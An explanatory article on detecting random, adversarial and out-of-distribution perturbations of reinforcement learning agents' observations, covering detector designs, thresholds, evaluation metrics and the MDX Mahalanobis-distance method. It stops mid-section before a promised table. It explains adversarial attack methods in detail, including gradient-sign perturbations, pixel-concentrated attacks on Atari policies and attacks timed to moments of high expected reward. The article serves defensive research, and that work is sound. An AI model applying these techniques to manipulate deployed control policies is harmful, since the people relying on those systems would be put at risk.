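# Detecting random, adversarial and out-of-distribution perturbations of a reinforcement learning agent's observations

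## What is a perturbed observation, and what does a detector do with it?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, a function that maps each observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. A noisy sensor, an attacker or a situation unlike anything in training can give the policy a misleading observation. The policy still returns an action, and often nothing about that action shows that the observation was bad. A detector is a program that runs beside the policy and raises an alarm when the data stop resembling those of normal operation, so that a person or a safer controller can take over.

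### The agent loop

In LunarLander, for example, a small simulated task, the agent has to land a spacecraft on a landing pad. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation, the observation at each time step consists of eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, its angle, its angular velocity, and two flags that show whether each leg touches the ground. The policy picks one of four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. The simulator then computes the next state from the current state and the action, and the loop starts again.

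An episode, or one run of the task, ends when the craft crashes, drifts out of view or comes to rest. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100, with smaller rewards and penalties along the way for position, speed, tilt and engine use. A total of 200 counts as solving the task. For *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for detectors, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a policy on this task for 210,000 steps, after which it averaged about 230 points. They used that one policy, without further training, for all their tests.

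### True state and observation

As long as the eight numbers are accurate, there is little reason to distinguish the observation from the state of the craft. A perturbation separates them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, described this situation with a model that they call the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the loop above in mathematical form: the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Their version adds a function ν, which replaces the true state s with a perturbed state ν(s) before the policy receives it:

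$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here π is the policy, $a_t$ is the action at step t, and p gives the environment's transition probabilities. The policy chooses an action for ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. Suppose the lander is falling at a height of 0.2 while its altimeter reads 0.8. Leaving the main engine off may be a good choice at 0.8, but the lander continues its fall from 0.2.

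The model confines ν(s) to a set B(s) of permitted perturbations, usually states close to s, because the problem would be trivial if ν could replace any state with any other. For the lander, B(s) might contain every reading within a sensor's stated error. An older model for agents with imperfect information, the partially observable Markov decision process, assigns fixed probabilities to the observations that each state can produce. Fixed probabilities cannot represent a worst case, because the most damaging perturbation depends on the policy under attack.

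In a three-state example, Zhang and colleagues let the adversary swap the states that the policy receives, and a policy that was optimal without interference earned no reward. A policy that acted at random was unaffected. They also proved that the reward lost to the worst permitted perturbation is at most a constant times the largest change that a permitted perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities. So a perturbation that never changes those probabilities does not reduce the reward, however strange the readings look. Most detectors, however, measure how unusual the data are rather than how much harm they will do. Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, call it a common misconception that all anomalies are dangerous.

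*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls a change to the observations alone a sensory anomaly, which in the formula is a change to ν. It calls a change to the environment's behaviour, such as different gravity, a semantic anomaly. This kind alters p, and every observation may still be accurate.

### Why checking observations one by one is not enough

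A policy's action helps to produce its next observation, so an error at one step can make later observations unusual, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph can still receive an ordinary one next. In the altimeter example, the engine stays off, and one step later the craft is lower and faster than it should be. Even if the altimeter then recovers, its true reading describes a situation that the policy may hardly ever have met in training. A detector might miss the false reading, which looked like a normal descent, and raise its alarm on the accurate one that follows. Müller and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that drives into a shelf because someone has moved it. Products fall, block the way and damage the robot, so one unfamiliar situation produces several more.

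Many experiments leave this feedback out. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues apply five of their nine faults, including Gaussian sensor noise, to recordings of finished runs. The policy never acted on the noise, so the recorded actions came from π(·|s) rather than π(·|ν(s)). This lets every detector be scored on exactly the same data, but the test measures only whether the noise is visible, and the crash that the noise might have caused never happens. The recording can also contain a mismatch between observation and action that a live run would not have. The benchmark applies engine and physics faults during the run, because a recording altered afterwards would show states that the executed actions could not have produced.

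### What a detector can use

The simplest detectors use only the current observation. They learn which combinations of the eight numbers occur in normal landings and give a high anomaly score to any combination far from all of these, for instance a craft high above the pad with both leg flags on. They need no access to the policy. They can miss a false reading that would be normal at another moment, such as an observation that arrives several steps late.

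Other detectors use the policy network itself. The activations of its last hidden layer form a feature vector, a summary of the observation from which the network computes its action. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) measures how far a new feature vector lies from those that clean observations produce for each action. A detector can also use the action probabilities. If a policy normally puts nearly all its probability on one engine and suddenly spreads it evenly over four actions, the observation may be unlike those it was trained on. This check would miss an attack that makes the policy give a bad action high probability. Both methods need access to the network, and Müller and colleagues point out that a robot manufacturer may refuse it, leaving the detector with only observations and actions. They also expect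 rewards to be missing after training, because somebody would have to judge each action.

A transition-based detector learns a transition model, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and uses the prediction error as its score. If the main engine fires and the craft's fall does not slow, the error is large even though each observation looks ordinary on its own. The detector depends on how well the model predicts normal behaviour, and some normal events, such as a leg striking the ground, are hard to predict.

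A detector can also take a window of recent steps. Noise that is small at every step may still change the average, or how closely each reading resembles the last. Nasvytis and colleagues compute a large set of statistics over such a window, separately for each number in the observation. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaces that set, which it reports as 794 statistics, with two: the mean of the window and a measure of how closely the latest value resembles the earlier ones. In experiments on standard simulated tasks, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points on average and needed roughly 600 times less computation. Many of the faults in these tests seem to leave fairly simple traces.

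### Fitting the detector and setting the threshold

Nobody can collect examples of every possible fault, so most of these detectors are trained only on clean runs. The usual procedure is to finish training the policy, freeze it, run it in the unperturbed environment and fit the detector to the recordings. The policy is frozen first because further training would change its feature vectors and the states it visits, leaving the detector with an outdated model of normal data.

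Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, keep four separate sets of clean runs for each policy. They fit the detector on 30 episodes. From another 20 they compute the normal mean and spread of their own detector's score at each time step, since scores drift during a clean episode (a craft that is touching down is harder to predict than one in free fall). They set the threshold on 20 more and test on the last 20. An alarm follows whenever

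$$S_t \ge h,$$

where $S_t$ is the anomaly score at step t and h is the threshold. They place h at the 95th percentile of the clean scores, which should produce alarms on about 5% of clean steps. On the test runs nearly all of their fifteen detectors came within half a percentage point of that figure. The test runs, though, came from the same simulator and policy as the calibration runs. A real machine that ages, or works in different weather, offers no such guarantee.

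Zhang, Sun and colleagues assume that the feature vectors for each action follow a Gaussian distribution, which lets them read the threshold from a chi-squared table at a chosen confidence level. This method needs no calibration runs, but the threshold's accuracy depends on how well the assumption holds. A more cautious rule sets the threshold at the highest score that any held-out clean step produced, which makes both false alarms and early warnings rare.

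### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector with a threshold of 2.0 gives the first ten steps of a landing, all clean, scores of 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.4, 2.3, 1.0, 1.2, 0.7, 1.6 and 1.3. At step 11 the altimeter fails, and the next five steps score 1.5, 1.9, 2.6, 3.1 and 2.2.

One clean step out of ten reaches the threshold, so the false-positive rate (FPR) is 10%. Three perturbed steps out of five reach it, so the true-positive rate (TPR) is 60%. The first alarm after the failure comes at step 13, which makes the detection delay two steps. All of these figures except the AUROC depend on the threshold:

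| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Detection delay | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 20% | 100% | 0 steps | 0.92 |
| 2.0 | 10% | 60% | 2 steps | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 40% | 2 steps | 0.92 |

The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Five perturbed and ten clean steps make 50 pairs. If the perturbed step scores higher in 46 of them, the AUROC is 46/50, or 0.92. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

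Researchers also report the FPR at 95% TPR, which is the FPR at the highest threshold that still catches at least 95% of the perturbed steps. In the example, that threshold is 1.5 and the FPR is 20%. Finding the threshold requires the scores of the perturbed steps, which an operator does not have in advance, so this metric can be used to compare detectors but not to set one up.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise its alarm late. When Mittag and colleagues ran eight detectors on LunarLander, the one with the best average AUROC was also the slowest to raise an alarm, because they had set its threshold at the highest clean score. A short delay can also be misleading. With an FPR of 5% per step, a detector that scores at random would raise its first alarm about 20 steps after any fault, if its alarms were independent. The same FPR means about 25 false alarms in a clean run of 500 steps,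 which is far too many for a human operator. Müller and colleagues warn of alert fatigue and needless switching between policies.

Averaging the score over several steps removes some of the false alarms but delays detection. In their study of transition-based detection, Mittag and colleagues lengthened the averaging window from 1 step to 20 for faults of medium severity in six simulated tasks. The AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.969, and the mean delay grew from 2.2 steps to 6.2. Whether four more steps are acceptable depends on how quickly the machine can reach an unsafe state.

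### What "deployed" means

In this literature, a "deployed" policy is usually a frozen policy that runs in a simulator after training. Nasvytis and colleagues note that researchers often imitate the deployment environment by adding anomalies to the training environment. Zhang, Sun and colleagues experiment on Atari video games, though they write of applying a detector in the noisy real world. The "fixed deployed policy" of Mittag and colleagues acts in six simulated tasks, where each fault begins abruptly at a known time step. They acknowledge that this set-up leaves out real sensor noise, hardware wear and faults that occur together. In OOD-RL-Bench, the detectors score each run only after it has ended, so the detection delay is the delay an alarm would have had during the run.

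## How do random, adversarial and out-of-distribution perturbations differ?

In a simulator, the code that perturbs the observations defines each kind of perturbation exactly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues implemented all three kinds for policies that play Atari games from the screen image. Their random perturbation is Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation. Their adversarial perturbation is a small change to each frame, computed from the policy's gradients to make its least likely action more likely. Their out-of-distribution (OOD) observations are frames from a different game. The journal version, *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds classical control tasks and driving scenarios.

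### Random perturbations

Random perturbations do not depend on the policy. They stand for the errors of a cheap sensor or a bad cable, and any policy that used the same sensor would receive the same noise. In the simplest case the observation is

$$o_t = s_t + \sigma z_t, \qquad z_t \sim N(0, I),$$

where $s_t$ is the true state, σ sets the size of the noise, and the entries of $z_t$ are independent standard normal numbers.

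A single σ makes sense for pixels, which share one scale. The lander's readings have different scales, so Mittag and colleagues, in their study of transition-based detection, set the noise on each reading in proportion to how much that reading varies in clean runs. Gaussian noise is also unbounded, so a large draw can turn a downward speed into an upward one, and a detector cannot tell from that reading alone that noise was added.

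Random noise usually does less harm than an attack of the same size. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests driving policies on noise drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius 0.05. The noise changed the action of the paper's own policy by at most 0.15, but changed a rival method's action by more than 0.2 in a few instances. Deviations of this size may not cause an accident, but they can make the ride unpleasant.

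Most experiments draw fresh noise at every step. Nasvytis and colleagues object that real faults often persist: dust on a robot's camera lens produces the same systematic error frame after frame. They imitate this with an autoregressive process, in which each noise value depends on the one before:

$$Y_t = \varphi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

They use φ = 0.95 as an example. If the fresh part ε has a standard deviation of 1, the noise as a whole has a standard deviation of about 3.2, but it typically changes by only about 1.0 between steps. Independent noise of the same overall size would change by about 4.5. A detector that looks for sudden jumps therefore has a much weaker signal to detect.

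A delayed observation differs from other sensor faults in that its values were once correct. It still belongs with them because the delay, like those faults, does not depend on the policy.

### Adversarial perturbations

An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation to harm a policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) defines it as any perturbation that raises the probability of the worst action in the current state. The worst action here is the one with the lowest Q-value, which is the total reward (with later rewards counting for less) that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. An observation attack tampers only with the agent's observations. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also describes attacks on the environment, the rewards,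 the actions and the policy itself.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues use the loss function of Pattanaik and colleagues and take the least likely action as the worst one. The attacker first runs the policy on the true observation s and picks out that action, $a_w$. The loss is $J(s) = -\log \pi(a_w \mid s)$, which is large as long as the action is unlikely. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, then shows how J changes with each pixel, and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers J:

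$$s' = s - \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_s J(s))$$

No pixel moves by more than ε, so s′ stays inside a ball of radius ε around s, where distance is the largest change to any one pixel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for image classifiers. FGSM takes little compute because it needs only one gradient, but it treats the network as linear near s, so it may miss the most damaging change in the ball.

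Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, had already used FGSM against reinforcement learning policies, with a different loss that makes the policy's preferred action less likely. Pattanaik and colleagues object that this need not make the worst action more likely, because the policy may switch to the next most likely action, which could be almost as good.

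The least likely action is only a guess at the worst one. The two coincide if the policy's probabilities come directly from its Q-values and those Q-values are roughly right. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) checked each of Pong's six actions by hand and found that several have the same effect on the paddle, so an attack can change the agent's action without affecting the game.

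An adversarial perturbation can be too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to represent. Huang and colleagues used three algorithms to train policies for four Atari games, then attacked the policies' observations, whose pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. In many cases, an ε of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. Neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are 1/255 apart, or about 0.004, so the attacked frame became identical to the original when they converted it to that format. An attacker would therefore have to alter the values inside the agent's software, after the 8-bit stage.

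Huang and colleagues also let the attacker concentrate the same total change on a few pixels. Their policies receive 28,224 input values at a time (four frames of 84 by 84 pixels), so an ε of 0.001 per value adds up to about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In Pong, such an attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. For a given ε, these attacks did the most damage of the three types they compared, though a person could see the changes.

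The attacker does not always need the policy itself. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one policy and applied them to another trained separately for the same game. These attacks were weaker but still did considerable damage in most games. An attacker can also be a second network that learns by reinforcement learning which change to add to each observation. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as black-box, meaning that it works without access to the policy's gradients.

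An attacker can also choose when to perturb the observations. Kos and Song attacked a Pong policy with an ε of 0.001. Perturbing only every tenth frame had little effect, but computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. They then attacked only when the policy's estimate of future reward was high, which happened when it was close to scoring. This perturbed about 120 frames per episode, against 125 when perturbing only every tenth frame, and did far more damage. A detector that averages its score over many steps could dilute such short bursts.

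### Out-of-distribution observations

Random and adversarial perturbations add an error to a correct observation, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) observation, such as a frame from another game, may be accurate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of an agent that trained by day and then operates at night. Its camera may work perfectly, and there is no "true" daytime image for a filter to recover.

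Whether an observation is OOD depends on the policy's training data, so a night-time image is not OOD for a policy that trained at night. An OOD observation has no size comparable to the σ of random noise or the ε of an adversarial perturbation. It can only be measured by its distance from the training observations. OOD conditions also tend to last, and they may develop gradually, as dusk does.

Frames from another game are an extreme case of out-of-distribution observations, because the shapes, the layout and often the colours all differ. A detector that separates them from normal frames might still fail to detect a slightly larger paddle in the original game.

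### What the same pixel budget does inside the network

A linear example, which follows the reasoning of Goodfellow and colleagues, shows why an attack can do so much more than noise of the same size. Suppose that an output of a network is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels and that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Every one of these changes pushes the output in the same direction, so it moves by

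$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.0.$$

Now replace the attack with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 on each pixel. Half of the changes push the output up and half push it down, and they nearly cancel. The average movement is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 0.01.$$

The attack moves the output about 100 times as far, even though both changes put the image at a straight-line pixel distance of about 1 from the original.

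The factor of 100 is the square root of the number of pixels. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that noise in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial change before it alters a linear classifier's decision, where d is the number of input values. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between two decisions does not curve too sharply, and it matched their measurements on the image networks of the time. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) finds the same scaling for Gaussian noise if the linear classifier's weights are random.

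Results from Pong roughly fit this account. Kos and Song used frames of 42 by 42 pixels, so √d is 42. Random noise between 0 and 0.02 hardly affected their policy, noise between 0 and 0.05 severely degraded its play, and FGSM was already effective at 0.001. The ratio of 50 between 0.05 and 0.001 is only rough evidence, because the policy is not linear and noise that is never negative also brightens the whole image.

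The gap between the effects of adversarial and random perturbations is small when the agent has few inputs. If each of the lander's eight readings may change by at most ε, an attack moves a linear output at most √8, or about 2.8, times as far as noise of standard deviation ε. Pattanaik and colleagues nevertheless degraded policies on low-dimensional tasks such as Cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. This is likely in part because their attack perturbs the observations in a harmful direction at every step, so the bad actions add up over an episode, whereas random errors would partly cancel.

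Because of these differences, the perturbations a detector catches depend on whether it reads pixels or feature vectors. In the 10,000-pixel example, the noise and the attack change the pixels by the same amount. A detector that reads pixels might catch both in a game with a perfectly constant background, and neither through a real camera with noise of its own. A detector that reads feature vectors would probably catch the attack, because an attack has to change the features to change the action. It would probably miss the noise, which hardly changes the features. Noise that weak hardly affects the policy either, but it may be the first sign of a failing sensor.

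### Where the kinds overlap

Enough random noise makes any observation OOD. In the linear example, where pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), noise would need a standard deviation of 1.0 per pixel to match the attack, which would make the picture unrecognisable. A complete sensor failure can also make an observation OOD. When Mittag and colleagues set some of a policy's readings to zero, the combined observation fell well outside the clean data, which seldom contain exact zeros for those readings.

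Adversarial inputs are also improbable under the training data, according to Goodfellow and colleagues. OOD detectors can still miss them, because the most common detectors measure distance, and an improbable input can lie very close to a normal frame. An attack can also lead to OOD observations indirectly, when the bad actions it causes take the agent into unfamiliar situations, as the false altimeter reading did.

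Random noise becomes an attack when someone selects among samples according to their effect on the policy. In the simplest attack by Pattanaik and colleagues, which they call naive, the attacker draws several samples of random noise at each step and keeps the one that leads to the action with the lowest value. Fawzi and colleagues analysed an intermediate case, in which an attacker can freely combine m random directions. To succeed, the change must be √(d/m) times as long as the best possible attack, where d is the number of pixels. With 10,000 pixels and 100 random directions, that is 10 times as long, compared with 100 times for a single random direction.

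Experiments on training give conflicting evidence about how closely random and adversarial perturbations are related. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on images with random noise of the same maximum size as their attack. It still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked images, about the same as the 89% without such training, whereas training on attacked images reduced this to 18%. Kos and Song found that retraining a Pong policy on random noise made it more resistant to FGSM. Their noise had a maximum of 0.05 or 0.1, which is 5 to 100 times the size of the attacks they tested. This larger noise may explain the difference, since the linear example suggests that noise has to be much larger than an attack to disturb a network as much.

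### What counts as out-of-distribution?

Researchers largely agree on what random noise and adversarial attacks are, but not on what OOD means. The term comes from image classification, where an OOD image shows something outside the known classes. A zebra is OOD for a classifier of cats and dogs, but a noisy photograph of a cat is not, because it still shows a cat. Reinforcement learning data have no such labels. Three faults of the lander illustrate how far the definitions diverge: noise on the altimeter, a tumble through angles the policy rarely encountered in training, and a drop in gravity.

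Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) give the narrowest definition in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They reserve "out-of-distribution" for severe changes to the Markov decision process that alter how states follow from actions. They exclude sensor noise, which they argue only hides part of the state without changing the environment's behaviour, and which classical methods can already detect in most reinforcement learning set-ups. Of the three faults, only the drop in gravity would qualify, and only if it were severe.

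Haider and colleagues call a change "severe" if it should hurt the policy's performance. After a minor change, the policy should perform as before, and the detector isn't expected to raise an alarm. In their four simulated control tasks, the disturbances they classed as minor reduced the policies' reward by at most about 1%. Under this definition, a detector doesn't fail by missing a harmless change. It also means that the same drop in gravity could be OOD for one policy and not for a more robust one. Haider and colleagues admit that considering only the two extremes may oversimplify some cases.

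Nasvytis and colleagues include sensor noise in what they call "generalised OOD detection", which covers both sensory anomalies (in the observations) and semantic ones (in the environment's behaviour). They wanted to align the vocabulary with the rest of machine learning, because earlier papers used OOD detection and anomaly detection interchangeably and sometimes in conflicting ways. In one of their constructions, they generate a table of noise values. If they add it to the observation after the environment has computed the next state, the anomaly is sensory. If they add the same values to the state beforehand, it is semantic, because the environment then responds differently. For the lander, altimeter noise is sensory and a drop in gravity is semantic. The tumble is neither, because the sensors and the physics are both normal. Several later works use these terms, including the detector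 paper by Aljaafari and colleagues and the safety-assurance review with the day-to-night example, which cites changed tyre friction as a semantic shift.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, want the definition of OOD to include the tumble. They separate state-based OOD, where the agent reaches a state it seldom met in training, from environment-based OOD, where the transitions themselves differ from those in training. They include both because detectors based on earlier definitions each miss something. Methods that measure the policy's uncertainty miss perturbed data, while methods that look for changed transitions miss unfamiliar states. Under this scheme, all three lander faults are OOD, and altimeter noise is environment-based. The scheme may be too broad, because it also counts a state with a highly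 random outcome as state-based OOD, even if the agent met that state thousands of times in training and nothing has changed since.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, take the label to mean only that conditions in deployment differ from those in training. Because the label does not show what changed, they ask researchers to name the component: the initial states, the observations, the way the policy is carried out, the transitions or the rewards. Altimeter noise is then a shift in the observations, and lower gravity is a shift in the transitions. The tumble could result from any of these changes, or from none. None of the studies they mapped onto their taxonomy had tested a shift in the observations.

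Their advice seems sound, because a claim that a detector "finds OOD" is hard to interpret without knowing which fault the researchers injected. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues count faults in observations, timing, actions and dynamics all as OOD, so a detector could have a good average score and still miss most changes in dynamics. How to classify frames from another game also depends on the definition. If the frames replace the picture while Pong is still running, Nasvytis and colleagues would call them a sensory anomaly. If the agent is actually playing the other game, the dynamics have changed too, and Haider and colleagues would also call it OOD.

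In the table, an OOD observation is one that training hardly ever produced, which is the sense Zhang, Sun and colleagues intended.

| | Random | Adversarial | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Sensor or transmission error | An attacker | A situation that training hardly ever produced |
| Size | Standard deviation σ | At most ε, per pixel or in total | No set size, only a distance from the training data |
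| Relation to the policy | None | Aimed at the policy, or at a similar one | Depends on the policy's training data |
| Pattern over time | Fresh at each step, or persistent like dust on a lens | Every frame, or only at chosen moments | Usually lasts, and may come on gradually |
| Correct observation underneath | Yes | Yes | The observation may itself be correct |
| Construction of Zhang, Sun and colleagues | Gaussian noise | Gradient-sign step towards the least likely action | Frames from another game |
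| Output change in the linear example, at 0.01 per pixel | About 0.01 | 1.0 | Not applicable |

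## Can one detector catch all three kinds?

An operator who puts a trained policy to work does not know whether its next bad observation will come from a worn cable, an attacker or an unfamiliar situation. One option is to run a separate detector for each and to raise an alarm whenever any of them does. The false alarms then add up. If each of three detectors has an FPR of 5%, and their false alarms are independent, the combination has an FPR of

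$$1 - 0.95^3 = 14.3\%.$$

In a clean run of 500 steps, that means about 71 false alarms instead of 25. The combined false alarm rate depends on how much the three detectors' false alarms overlap, ranging from 5% if all three always go off at the same steps to 15% if no two ever do.

The operator can raise the thresholds until the combined FPR falls back to 5%, which leaves each detector an FPR of about 1.7%, but higher thresholds miss more faults. Suppose each detector's clean scores follow a standard normal distribution, and a fault raises the score of the detector built for it by two standard deviations. Alone, at an FPR of 5%, that detector would catch 64% of the perturbed steps. At 1.7% each, the three together would catch 47%, including a few chance alarms from the other two. A single general detector with an FPR of 5% would match them if the fault raised its score by 1.57 standard deviations.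 So a general detector can be about a fifth less sensitive to each fault than the specialist for that fault and still do as well as the three specialists combined.

Its alarm is less informative, however, because one general score does not show the operator which kind of perturbation has occurred.

### Why the last hidden layer is a natural place to look

The best-known attempt at a single detector is a method by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, named MDX in the journal version, which uses the policy's feature vectors. The network computes its action from the feature vector alone, so noise, an attack or an out-of-distribution scene can change the action only by changing that vector. A detector that monitors the vector therefore doesn't need a model of what caused the change.

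Not every perturbation makes the feature vector abnormal. A believable but false altimeter reading, for example, would move it from one normal value to another. The method can work only if harmful perturbations usually move the feature vector to values that clean observations do not produce, which needs to be tested experimentally.

### How MDX computes its score

Zhang, Sun and colleagues collect feature vectors from clean observations and group them by the action the policy chose. For each action c, they fit a Gaussian distribution with mean vector $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of model in 2018 to detect OOD and adversarial inputs to image classifiers, with image classes in place of MDX's actions.

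For a new observation s with feature vector f(s), the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to each action's mean and keeps the smallest:

$$D_c^2(s) = (f(s)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (f(s)-\mu_c), \qquad M(s) = \min_c D_c^2(s)$$

Take a policy with only two features and, for now, one action, whose clean feature vectors have mean (0, 0), a variance of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. The features are uncorrelated, so the squared distance is each feature's squared deviation divided by its variance, added up:

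- For the point (3, 0), it is 9/4 + 0 = 2.25.
- For the point (0, 3), it is 0 + 9/0.25 = 36.

In two dimensions, 95% of Gaussian points have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 5.99. With that threshold, the point (3, 0) passes and (0, 3) raises an alarm, although both are three units from the mean. This is because the first feature often varies that much in normal operation and the second almost never does.

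The distance is even more useful when features are correlated. If both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they nearly always rise and fall together. The squared distance is then about 2.4 for the point (1.5, 1.5) but 45 for (1.5, −1.5). A detector that checked each feature separately would pass both points, because 1.5 standard deviations is not unusual for either feature.

If there is a second action, whose clean feature vectors have mean (0, 4) and the original variances of 4 and 0.25, the point (0, 3) no longer raises an alarm. It is one unit from the new mean, so its squared distance is 1/0.25 = 4. This is reasonable, since the policy does produce such feature vectors when it takes the second action. But an attack that moves the feature vector from (0, 0) to (0, 4) changes the action and still gets a score of zero, because (0, 4) is the second action's mean.

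### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold of 5.99 follows from the assumption that the feature vectors for action c are Gaussian. Multiplying by $\Sigma_c^{-1}$ amounts to rotating the feature vector until its components are uncorrelated, then dividing each component by its standard deviation. Under the Gaussian assumption, this leaves p independent standard normal numbers, where p is the number of features. The squared distance is the sum of their squares, which by definition has a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, so we can look up the threshold in a table.

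The 5% threshold for the squared distance is about 67.5 with 50 features and about 566 with 512, a common size for the last hidden layer of an Atari network. A fault in a single feature is harder to detect when there are more features. Each feature of a clean observation adds 1 to the squared distance on average, so if a fault disturbs one of 50 features, the other 49 add about 49 and the disturbed one must add the remaining 18.5. It must therefore lie about 4.3 standard deviations from its mean, compared with 1.96 for a detector that monitors only that feature. With 512 features, it must lie about 7.4 standard deviations away.

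Zhang, Sun and colleagues reduce the feature vectors to 50 dimensions, which lessens the dilution and makes the covariance matrices much easier to estimate. A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 separate entries, compared with 1,275 for 50 features. If the policy chose some action in fewer than 512 clean frames, the larger matrix cannot be inverted, so the distance to that action is undefined.

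The reduction may also discard useful evidence, because the usual method, principal component analysis, keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, concluded that on image classifiers the distance works because of information that is not useful for classification, much of it in directions where clean features hardly vary. A small displacement in such a direction produces a large distance, as with the second feature in the example. They also called it implausible that all classes share one covariance matrix, as the 2018 method assumes. MDX avoids that assumption by fitting a separate matrix for each action.

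### The robust fit

If the data used to fit a detector contain a fault, the detector can miss that same fault later. Suppose that 80 of 100 recorded values of one feature are clean, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that an unnoticed fault set the other 20 to exactly 10. The mean of all 100 is 2 and their variance is 16.8. A new value of 10 then has a squared distance of 64/16.8, or 3.81, which is just under the one-dimensional threshold of 3.84, so the detector does not flag it.

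The robust version of the method replaces the ordinary mean and covariance with estimates from the minimum covariance determinant method, a standard tool of robust statistics. This method searches for the subset of the data, usually at least half of it, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures the volume that the points occupy, so the search finds the most tightly packed majority and computes the mean and covariance from it. In the example, that majority would consist of clean values, and a value of 10 would have a squared distance near 100.

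The method fails once more than half of an action's data are faulty. A rare action can pass this limit even when less than half of all the data are faulty. If an attack keeps provoking an action the policy otherwise seldom takes, most of the recordings for that action come from the attack.

### The conformal version

The journal version adds a variant that drops the Gaussian assumption. It uses conformal inference, which compares each new score with the scores of clean observations held out from the fit. For example, if 30 of 999 held-out scores are at least as high as the new score, then 31 of 1,000 are that high when the new observation is counted, so the p-value is 0.031. Raising an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.05 or lower produces false alarms on 5% of clean observations, whatever the shape of the score's distribution. Prashant and colleagues set their threshold similarly, but for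 a score computed from transitions.

According to *Understanding Conformal Inference*, the documentation of an anomaly detection package, this guarantee assumes that the held-back data and the new data are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same distribution. Successive frames of a game resemble each other, so 999 frames from two episodes carry far less information than 999 frames from 999 episodes. For data that shift, as when a machine ages, the documentation recommends a weighted version of the method, which requires some estimate of how the data have changed.

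The 5% is also a statement about clean observations only. A score that ignored its input and returned random numbers would satisfy it perfectly.

### What the Atari experiments found

In the preprint, Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested policies for Atari games on balanced sets, in which half the observations are clean and half perturbed. They report the accuracy, or the share of observations that the detector classifies correctly. On such a set, a detector that never raises an alarm scores 50%, and so does one that always does. Accuracy depends on the two error rates as follows:

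$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \quad \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1.$$

The difference between TPR and FPR is easier to interpret, because it is zero when perturbed observations raise no more alarms than clean ones. These are the preprint's accuracies for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, with the differences worked out from them:

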